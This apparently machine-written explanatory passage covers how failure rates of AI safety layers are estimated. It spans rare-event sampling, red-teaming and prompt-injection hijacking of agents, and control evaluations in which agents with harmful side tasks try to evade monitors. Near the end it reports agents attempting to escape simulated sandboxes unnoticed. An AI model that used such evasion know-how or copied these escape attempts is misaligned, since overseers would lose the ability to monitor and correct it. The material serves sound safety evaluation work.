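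Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject capture-recapture for content moderation, because obvious errors are more likely to turn up in both audits and appeals. They use confirmed reports to set a minimum instead. Each confirmed report is a miss that really happened, so there must be at least that many, whatever leads people to report some misses and not others. For a gate:

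miss rate ≥ C / (T + C)

where C is the number of confirmed misses and T the number of dangerous actions that the safety layer correctly stopped. T has to include the correct blocks made by every component, or the minimum will be too high.

The two lists in the example contain 46 different misses, and the gate correctly blocked 300 dangerous actions, so the miss rate is at least 46/346, or 13%. The true rate is 25%, but the lists don't show how far it is above the minimum. Reports may also fall because people stop reporting, so a fall is not evidence of improvement. However, if the team had promised to keep the miss rate below 10%, the 46 confirmed cases would show that it had failed, even if a quarter of them had been confirmed by mistake.

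## Estimating failures too rare to observe

An audit of live traffic can only find dangerous actions that the monitor or permission system has already let through. A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how often that will happen, but if the failure is rare enough, an ordinary test will not produce any examples.

Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per action, and agents take a million actions a day. The expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is

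1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day and gets one in a million wrong. It will make no errors on about 37% of days and two or more on about 26%. Over a week, the chance of at least one error is 99.9%, yet a test of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no errors. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million tests. Engineers and physicists have long estimated such rates from far fewer trials, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting their methods to language models.

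### Sampling from an altered model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. The same request can therefore get a thousand harmless responses and then a harmful one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a tester who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely any given response is, however rare.

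This makes it possible to apply importance sampling to responses the model has not yet produced, and not just to actions in a log. The tester samples from an altered model, one made likelier to produce the event, and then corrects for the alteration. Let p(y) be the original model's probability of giving response y, and q(y) the altered model's. Let h(y) be 1 if the event occurs in y and 0 if it doesn't. The rate we want is

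rate = sum over all y of p(y) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

rate = sum over all y of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The second line is the average of [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y) over responses from the altered model. So the tester draws k responses from that model, adds up the weights, p(y) / q(y), of those in which the event occurs, and divides by k. The estimate is right on average, provided the altered model can produce every response in which the original could fail.

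Ideally, the alteration makes every failing response more likely by the same factor. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the altered model fails half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. 
If 500 samples from the altered model contain about 250 failures, the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The standard error is less than 5% of that rate. With the original model, 500 samples would contain no failures 95% of the time, and it would take about 5 million samples to match that precision.

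### From single tokens to harmful responses

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem for language models. They tested methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular token when given strings of random tokens. The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so only the input is random. They chose target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and used 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

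Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to a model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then estimates the rate of a rare event from the distribution's tail. In one comparison, both this method and importance sampling over inputs beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which can be infeasible even when the rate is easy to calculate. For example, if a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives the rate immediately.

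The models had only one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, whereas the behaviour people worry about involves long sequences of text or actions.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete responses to fixed requests. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 responses to each. A grading model judged which responses were harmful.

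| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single response | In at least one of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then estimated the same rates by importance sampling, using the formula above. With 1,000 responses per request from an altered model, most estimates were close to the ones from 10,000 ordinary responses. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction is much smaller than in the toy case, partly because real importance weights vary from one response to the next.

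The 10,000 ordinary responses are an imprecise ground truth for the rarest events. One harmful response in 10,000 could come from a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request with no harmful responses among its 10,000. The experiment therefore tests the method only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the experiment can't show whether they are right.

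Rewording a request can greatly change its estimated failure rate. The researchers had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated rate was about 1 in 7 million for the original wording and 1 in 700 for the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words.

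### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting methods leave the model as it is and reach the rare event through a series of likelier ones. Suppose an agent opens a production database in 1 session in 100. In 1 in 100 of those sessions it decides to clear out old records, and in 1 in 100 of those it deletes records that are still in use. The overall rate is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

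The stages do not have to be independent, because each fraction counts only the sessions that reached the stage before.

To estimate the rate, a tester runs 1,000 sessions and saves the ten or so that open the database. The tester then runs 1,000 continuations from those saved points, saves the ones that reach the next stage, and runs another 1,000 from there. At best, these 3,000 runs are as informative as about 3 million ordinary sessions. The gain is smaller in practice because continuations of the same session resemble each other. The method also misses any failure that skips these stages, such as an agent destroying the records by overwriting a backup.

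If there are no obvious stages, the tester needs a score for how close each run came to failing, and can set each threshold so that, for example, the top tenth of runs pass. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried this on the benchmark by Wu and Hilton. Splitting is hard to apply to text because a token can't be changed slightly, so they made small random changes to the model's internal activations instead and scored each by how far the target token was from being the model's most likely output.

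Importance sampling over inputs often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate token probabilities. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was the most accurate method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did better than splitting. A developer who worries most about underestimating a risk may therefore prefer activation extrapolation.

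Parulekar and Liu also changed how they scored the methods. The earlier benchmark adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, partly to remove zeros, but nobody has the true rates in practice. The new score handles zeros directly and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They tested the same tiny models, though, and some of the activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any real text. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee.

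*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why agent failures are hard to split into stages. In a given session, an agent either deleted important data or it didn't, and there is no natural score for how close it came. The ideal score would be the chance of failure from the current point onwards, but at the start of the session that chance is the failure rate the tester is trying to find.

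Their method, published in September 2026, returns to importance sampling and finds an altered model without needing any examples of the event. They tested it on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. For these, they could check rates as low as 1 in a billion, because at each step of an ordinary run they could read off the probability that the token would come next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears, then averaging the totals over many runs, gives the true rate even if the token never appears.

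For 50-token outputs and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the compute for preparing the altered model, the method used roughly 950 times less compute. It did worse when the event required three different tokens in any order. At best, it then needed 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less total compute, and for the more common of these events it needed more compute than ordinary sampling.

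The researchers also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). This method repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and favours rewrites with more extreme scores. It worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Forecasting from the worst test cases

A developer may test a model on a few hundred requests but expect it to receive millions in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the test requests most likely to make the model fail. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model has never failed on that request. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of requests grows,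 and the method forecasts how fast.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, shows that the highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given level falls in a straight line as that level rises:

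log(share of requests scoring above s) = a × s + b

The method fits a line with coefficients a and b to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the number of requests expected in use.

In an invented example with 1,000 test requests, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 1,000. Extending the line gives:

| Requests | Forecast for the worst one |
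|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 |

The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the researchers report 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error in the main experiment was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

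Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled each request at least 100 times and checked the responses for a keyword, and the forecasts were still accurate. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, which is quite different from taking such actions as an agent.

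The method assumes that test requests come from the same source as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. They also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, which is only enough to get from a test of 1,000 cases to one day at a million uses.

Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could supply better elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. They used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and both sets probably contained rewordings of the same original requests.

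### What goes wrong with long sessions and imperfect judges

Importance sampling needs the probability of each response under both models. Making the altered models in these studies also required access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The developer of a closed model has these probabilities and weights, but an outside tester usually has neither. Forecasting can work from repeated sampling alone, at much greater expense, and splitting can too if the tester can restart sessions from saved points.

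Long outputs are harder to handle because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose each token adds an independent random error of about 5% to the weight. The table shows how many equally weighted hits would be equivalent to 1,000 actual hits.

| Tokens in the output | Effective number of hits |
|---|---|
| 50 | 880 |
| 1,000 | 82 |
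| 10,000 | less than 1 |

At 10,000 tokens, one or two enormous weights would determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, while an agent session can run to many thousands of tokens. Tool results don't add to the problem because, given the same actions, they are equally likely whichever model is acting, so they cancel out of the ratio.

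An altered model may also make one kind of failure much more likely while leaving another as rare as before. Suppose deletions and leaks each make up half of the true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The altered model produces deletions half the time, but leaks no more often than the original. In 500 samples, there is a 97.5% chance of seeing no leaks, and the estimate is then about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The observed weights are all equal, so they don't reveal the error. If a leak does turn up, it has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 20 times the true rate. The estimate would match the true rate if averaged over many runs, but almost every individual run gets it wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that their check on the spread of the weights cannot detect failures that never appeared in the sample.

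The judge that decides which outputs count as failures can raise more false alarms than there are real failures, as in an audit of live traffic. For a one-in-a-million event, the correction for labelling errors helps only if the tester knows the judge's false-alarm rate to within about one in a million. False alarms are especially damaging in importance sampling because harmless outputs have large weights. In the toy case, they have a weight of about 2, so one wrongly flagged output among the 500 adds 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true rate. A person should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights.

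### A dangerous action that the gate allows

All these studies estimate how often a model does something. For a safety layer, the relevant event is a dangerous action that the layer allows, including one that no component examines. A written rule has to define "dangerous", and the test has to run with the gate switched on, because a denial changes what the agent tries next.

The rate at which dangerous actions get past the gate is the rate at which the agent attempts them multiplied by the false-allow rate, which is the share of those attempts that the gate allows. A tester could measure the two factors separately, but their product is correct only if the false-allow rate is measured on the same mix of dangerous actions that the agent attempts in real use. Importance sampling could in principle provide the right mix. The tester would change the agent but not the gate, so the gate's verdicts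 would not affect the weights used to correct for the change.

Suppose 1,000 sessions with an altered agent include 400 with one dangerous action each, and the gate allows 40 of those actions. If every dangerous session has a weight of 0.00025, the original agent does something dangerous in 1 session in 10,000, the false-allow rate is 10%, and a dangerous action gets through in 1 session in 100,000. But the 40 allowed actions might be ordinary-looking commands, which the original agent would issue relatively often. If the sessions containing them have weights of 0.001 and the other 360 still have weights of 0.00025, the false-allow rate is 31%, and a dangerous action gets through in 1 session in 25,000. An unweighted count would give a false-allow rate of 10% in both cases.

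Nobody appears to have published such an estimate. In the closest work, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to the internal states of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to estimate the chance that a chatbot violates policy in a turn of conversation when a given share of users are hostile. The estimates include violations that the classifier would have stopped. Where at least 1 user in 1,000 was hostile, they differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

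Wang and colleagues first estimate how often conversations produce internal states in the classifier close to those produced by known violations. To get the rate of violations, they multiply this estimate by precision (the share of these conversations that are violations) and divide by recall (the share of all violations that are among these conversations). The ratio of precision to recall depends on the mix of users and attacks, so measuring it requires labelled violations from the same mix. Wang and colleagues had to recalculate it for a second style of attack.

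Two other systems treat an agent's session as a chain of states, with a probability of moving from each to the next. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that uses such a chain to predict 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates the chance that a session will stay safe and intervenes when that chance falls too low. States like these could serve as the stages for splitting, but both systems were built to prevent violations, not to measure how many a gate lets through.

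With current methods, estimating the failure rate for a single action is more realistic than estimating it for a whole session. A tester could save random points from real sessions, alter the agent for the next command only, and estimate how often that command would be both dangerous and allowed. Many commands are short enough to keep the importance weights manageable, and a trial could start with failures common enough to check by ordinary sampling. This method would not count harm that builds up over several individually harmless steps.

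## What a miss rate against deliberate attacks means

Random sampling shows how often a safety layer fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker picks the cases and can keep looking until one gets through, so the miss rate depends on how hard the attacker looks. Testers imitate attackers by making dangerous cases on purpose, which is called red-teaming. A miss rate from red-teaming could be an average over known attacks, the result of a search for new ones, or a guess at the worst case, and these can differ greatly.

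### Average, search and worst case

The average miss rate is the share of a fixed set of attacks that the gate lets through. If the gate misses 6 of 200 known attacks, the rate is 3%. Adding 200 crude attacks that it always catches would halve the rate to 1.5% without any change to the gate.

The miss rate after a search is the rate for attacks developed against this particular system. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, compares this rate with the rate for known attacks on an agent built on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks were instructions planted in material the agent read. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model had resisted the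 known attacks much better than its predecessor, so a test using only those would have shown a large improvement and missed its weakness to new ones. The agent had no separate safety layer, but a gate can also stop known attacks and miss new ones.

The worst case is the highest miss rate that any attack could achieve. If a search finds an attack that gets through 40% of the time, the worst case is at least 40%, but failing to find a stronger attack doesn't set an upper limit. That limit has to come from the design, as with the gate that Shayoni and colleagues built, which checks actions against records that the attacks can't alter.

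In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model, but that far more attacks succeeded against some models than others. Knowing only that an attack was possible would not have helped a buyer choose a model.

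Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A set of attacks collected from a weak system will therefore tend to make a stronger one look more robust than it is. The 720 prompt-injection runs on each Claude model may have had this problem, because Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model.

### Why more attempts raise the chance of success

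Small chances add up over repeated attacks, just as false denials do over a long session. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the gate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If instead one attack in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average miss rate is still 1%, but repeating the same attack is no better than trying it once. Two gates with the same single-attempt miss rate can therefore offer very different protection against a persistent attacker.

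Real systems fall somewhere in between. CAISI repeated its attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attacks would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all five tasks, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. They show that when the number of attempts is large, the success rate within N attempts can be predicted from the rate within a smaller number, n:

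success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n / N)^α

Here α is smaller when more of the cases are very resistant, and the success rate then grows more slowly with the number of attempts. If attacks succeed on 40% of cases within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70% when α is 0.3 but 52% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one kind of attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong for an attacker who makes many. α depends on the cases, attack, model and judge, so a tester has to estimate it again when any of these changes.

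The number of attempts also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a monitor has a 23% chance of missing each attack, independent of the others. An outsider who loses nothing by failing has a 54% chance of at least one success in three attempts. An agent that developers would shut down after its first flagged attempt has only a 1% chance of making three attempts unnoticed. But if its first attempt does irreversible damage, the relevant figure is the 23% chance that the monitor misses that attempt. A test report should therefore state how many attempts it allowed and whether a block or flag ended the run.

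### Reporting effort with the result

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the safeguards of leading AI systems and has found ways past them in every system it has tested. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart. UK AISI's experts found attacks on both systems' safeguards against biological misuse, and the attacks worked about equally well. The success rates alone would make the two systems look equally safe, but the attack on one took about 40 times as much expert effort to find.

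Computer security has long used the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. It gives the example of one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that refuses nine times before complying. If the attacker gets ten attempts, both models have a failure rate of 100%. To distinguish such models, the paper plots the attacker's success rate against the computation spent and finds how much computation the attacker needs to succeed on half the requests.

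The least computationally intensive of their three attacks succeeded within ten attempts 99% of the time on the smallest model in one family and 94% of the time on the largest, but reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Computation is an imperfect measure of resistance because it includes the computation needed to run the model under attack. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would have seemed more resistant by this measure even if the attack had needed the same number of attempts on both.

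*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for such tests, records the number of queries, the time taken and the computation used. It also separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it. An attack that takes an expert three months to find may take anyone else a minute to repeat, so the difficulty of finding it offers little protection once someone has published it.

Testers of a safety layer should report at least the hours they spent, the number of attempts they made and what the red team knew. Cunningham and colleagues report most of this for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is 0.005 weaknesses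 per thousand attempts. Testers of the previous generation found 13 in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand.

This result isn't a miss rate, because most of the attempts were steps in a search and nobody counted how many got through. It is also less precise than it looks. If the new system had been no better than the old one, the testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Even that calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but they weren't, because people build on their earlier attempts.

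The miss rate also depends on who searches for attacks and how. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate version of the system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme then found attacks that worked across the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was a fair measure of what its participants could do, but not an upper limit on what other attackers could do.

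Measurements of how much effort an attack takes can be used to estimate risk. In a hypothetical example from May 2025, UK AISI describes how a developer could estimate the effort needed to get past its safeguards, then use a model of misuse to estimate how much that effort would slow down or deter malicious users. A success rate alone would not be enough for this calculation.

### Find, fix and re-test

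Red-teaming usually aims to improve a system as well as measure it, and developers who fix the weaknesses it finds need to know whether the fixes work beyond the cases that exposed them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot on Claude Code's auto mode. The work, described in Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), included inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, running existing benchmarks, and running tests in which an agent misbehaved on purpose. The inserted attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

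Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo re-tested auto mode on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

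Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for the held-out set. If it had also started at 12%, then 1,000 held-out attacks would have divided like this:

| | Caught after the changes | Missed after the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed before** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **Caught before** | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| **Total** | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The new miss rate would be 7.8%. Catches far outnumber misses, so losing 2% of the earlier catches cancels almost a third of the gain. If the gate had originally missed less than about 4% of attacks, the same two percentages would have left it with more misses than before.

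Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a classifier can judge the same action differently on two occasions. If the classifier had not improved, about as many attacks would have moved from missed to caught as from caught to missed. Saying that auto mode now catches half of the earlier misses therefore overstates the improvement, and the net change is a better measure. Anthropic doesn't report how false denials changed, so some of the gain could have come from a stricter gate, though the added information makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

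The held-out set reveals fixes that work only on attacks the developers have seen. A developer could get a perfect score on the shared set by adding a rule for each attack, without making the gate better at catching new ones. The held-out result is therefore stronger evidence than the fall from 12% to 7%, which includes the attacks Anthropic was trying to catch.

The protection has limits. Both sets came from the same red team, so they may share its blind spots. Attacks written for the old version also can't show what a new search aimed at the hardened version would find. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how large that difference can be. A held-out set also becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing changes by their score on it, so each new round needs new attacks. Apollo expects to run further campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when models become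 more dangerous.

The pilot also raised the question of when a gate should step in. It could block a risky change when the agent makes it, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish the result. If a gate waits, a test that scores each step separately would record a miss at the first step, even if the gate would have blocked the second in time. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand which step the gate has to stop.

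### Tests that assume a badly intentioned agent

In the CAISI tests, the attacker is a person outside the system. An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would hold if the agent itself were trying to cause harm unnoticed. Testers give an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a red team tries to get the side task done without the monitor flagging it. The miss rate is the share of the resulting records that the monitor fails to flag. This is useful even to developers who don't believe their agent has bad intentions, because if the monitor would catch an agent doing its best to cause harm, they can rely less on being right about the agent's intentions.

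Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published results from such tests alongside recent models. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on the red team by varying only the attacks, keeping the monitor and a set of 30 tasks the same. The monitor, which OpenAI had previously run in production, is built on GPT-5.4 and reads the agent's actions and reasoning after each session.

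When attackers made the least effort, the monitor missed 0.2% of harmful records (95% interval 0.0% to 1.2%). In the most successful attack test, it missed 23.0% (10.8% to 36.8%). Both figures are correct for the same monitor on the same tasks, and the intervals don't overlap, so chance does not explain the difference. Readers could not have predicted either result from the other's interval, because a confidence interval covers the uncertainty from having few cases, but not from having tried only one kind of attack.

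In one series of tests, each with more effort than the last, the miss rate rose like this:

| Stage | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 20.4% |
| 4 | 20.8% |

Results for separate types of harm suggest that the search was not close to the worst case when the miss rate levelled off at the end. On one type, the monitor caught every attack from the final stage of this series but missed 74% in a different test. On another, it missed 33% from this series and none in the other test. The highest miss rate that any of four tests found for each type, averaged across the five types with enough data, is about 42%, twice the level at which the series flattened out. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it uses the highest of several noisy results, each based on only about 20 to 45 records. Still, an attacker who could choose the best approach for each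 target would do better than any single test suggests.

The red team never got feedback from the GPT-5.4 monitor while developing its attacks, so a search aimed directly at that monitor might have pushed the miss rate above 23.0%. But attacks that did well on the 30 tasks could do badly elsewhere. The series that reached 20.8% never got above 0.7% on tasks in a second software environment.

The scoring rule also affects the miss rate, though much less. Griffin and colleagues count only records in which the agent did the harm. Flagging a failed attempt would also expose a dangerous agent, and counting those flags as catches would lower the miss rate from 20.8% to 17.5%.

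### Test attacks are stand-ins

Whether 0.2% or 23.0% is closer to the rate in real use depends on which attacks are more like real misconduct. Griffin and colleagues define the rate that matters as the chance that the monitor would fail to flag the record containing a deployed agent's first dangerous action. Nobody has examples of that action before deployment, so testers use attacks as stand-ins.

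Deliberate attacks staged for a test differ from real misbehavior. The agent may never attack under its normal instructions, the test environment may not resemble the company's real systems, and the harm that testers specify may not be the harm the agent would do. The test result is still useful, but we can't assume that the miss rate in deployment would be the same.

It is also hard to know whether the differences make the measured miss rate too high or too low. The testers' instructions can leave traces in the agent's record, such as a mention of a "side task" that no user asked for. These traces often expose the agent, which makes the measured rate too low. But Griffin and colleagues also saw the monitor treat such oddities as honest mistakes, which raised the rate. Real misconduct can have its own oddities. Anthropic's retrospective tests on a real incident revealed one that made a monitor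 miss the danger and that no published test had included.

Griffin and colleagues therefore want every such result to come with a "legitimacy argument", an explicit reason why performance on the test attacks is evidence of performance in deployment. For example, a tester might argue that the attacks resemble past incidents, or that they are harder to catch than anything the agent is likely to do. Published evaluations rarely include such an argument, and Griffin and colleagues regard making a convincing one as an unsolved problem.

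### Deliberately harsh tests

The most common such argument is that the test was harsher than reality. Testers give the red team more time, information and freedom than a real agent would have, so a monitor that still catches nearly everything should also catch less determined misconduct. This argument is appealing because nobody has to predict exactly what real misconduct will look like; the extra harshness is supposed to allow for that uncertainty.

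One objection is that people dismiss bad results from harsh tests as unrealistic. Anthropic, for instance, warns that the 7% from the Apollo pilot is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were "more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted". The warning is reasonable, since the attacks were designed to find failures. But if a developer would have accepted a low miss rate as proof of safety and explains away a high one, no result would count against the system. Developers can largely avoid this by writing down before the test what miss rate would count as a failure and what they would do about it.

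The other objection is that a team can try hard to attack a monitor and still run a mild test. The attacks that Griffin and colleagues had before their study produced miss rates of at most 0.5%. They worked for several more weeks with little success before they found three separate ways to raise the rate. If they had stopped during those weeks, they could have honestly reported that they had tried hard and that the monitor was strong. Testing one type of harm, however harshly, also leaves the others untested.

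This second problem is harder to fix. More time and a second red team with different methods make the test less likely to miss a serious weakness, but it could still miss one. Harsh tests are still worth running, because mild tests have the same problem and are less likely to find the weaknesses that exist.

A high miss rate is therefore the easiest result to use, because it proves that the weakness exists and engineers can read the missed records to work out what went wrong. In real use, the rate is a fair guide to what outsiders trying to steal data could achieve, since they search for weaknesses in a similar way. It is a much poorer guide to misses when an agent oversteps by accident while trying to finish a job.

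A low miss rate shows that one search, with a given amount of effort, found few attacks that got through. A rate of 0.2% after an afternoon's work is hardly evidence, while the same rate after months of work by several independent teams would be fairly reassuring about attackers with similar resources. Even then, the rate would support a claim about deployment only with an argument that real misconduct is no harder to catch than the attacks the teams tried.

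When different attacks give very different miss rates, averaging them is a mistake, because the average depends on how many tests of each kind the red team ran. The tester should report the whole range, with the effort behind each result. Anyone who relies on the low end must explain why the milder attacks better represent real attacks. A narrow range also needs an explanation, because the red team may only have tried similar attacks.

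Even comparisons between monitors can depend on the attack. Griffin and colleagues ran the same tests on a second monitor, which used the same instructions with a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B. The smaller model missed more harmful records than GPT-5.4 in one test (11.1% versus 6.4%) and fewer in another (16.0% versus 22.7%). The intervals overlap in both tests, so neither shows a clear difference between the monitors. The comparison was also uneven because the red team had used the smaller model for feedback but not GPT-5.4. A fair comparison would give the same red team the same number of hours against each monitor, then try every attack on both.

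## When the cases change after testing

Even a carefully measured error rate describes past cases, which came from particular users, tools and agents. All of these change once a product is in use. Distribution shift is the difference between the cases in testing and the cases in use. It can make a published error rate badly out of date even if the monitor stays the same.

### Which numbers move

| What changes | Miss rate | False-deny rate | Also affected |
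|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Same | Same | Precision, number of misses |
| Mix of dangerous actions | Changes | Same | Precision |
| Mix of harmless tasks | Same | Changes | Precision |
| New kind of danger | Unknown until tested | Same, unless someone retunes the gate | Coverage |
| New agent model | Can change | Can change | Attempts, coverage |

Precision can be misleading when the base rate changes, because it improves as dangerous actions become more common. If attackers raised the number of dangerous actions from 100 in a million to 1,000, the precision of the gate in the earlier example, which misses 10% of them, would rise from 0.9% to 8.3%. Reviewers would see a larger share of dangerous actions in their queue, but the number of misses would also rise, from 10 to 100.

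When a developer switches to a new agent model, the number of dangerous attempts to catch can change greatly. Anthropic tested several models on tasks they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

The attempts that remain may be harder to catch. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 gives the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off a monitor that read only the agent's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent,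 so it does not rise with every release.

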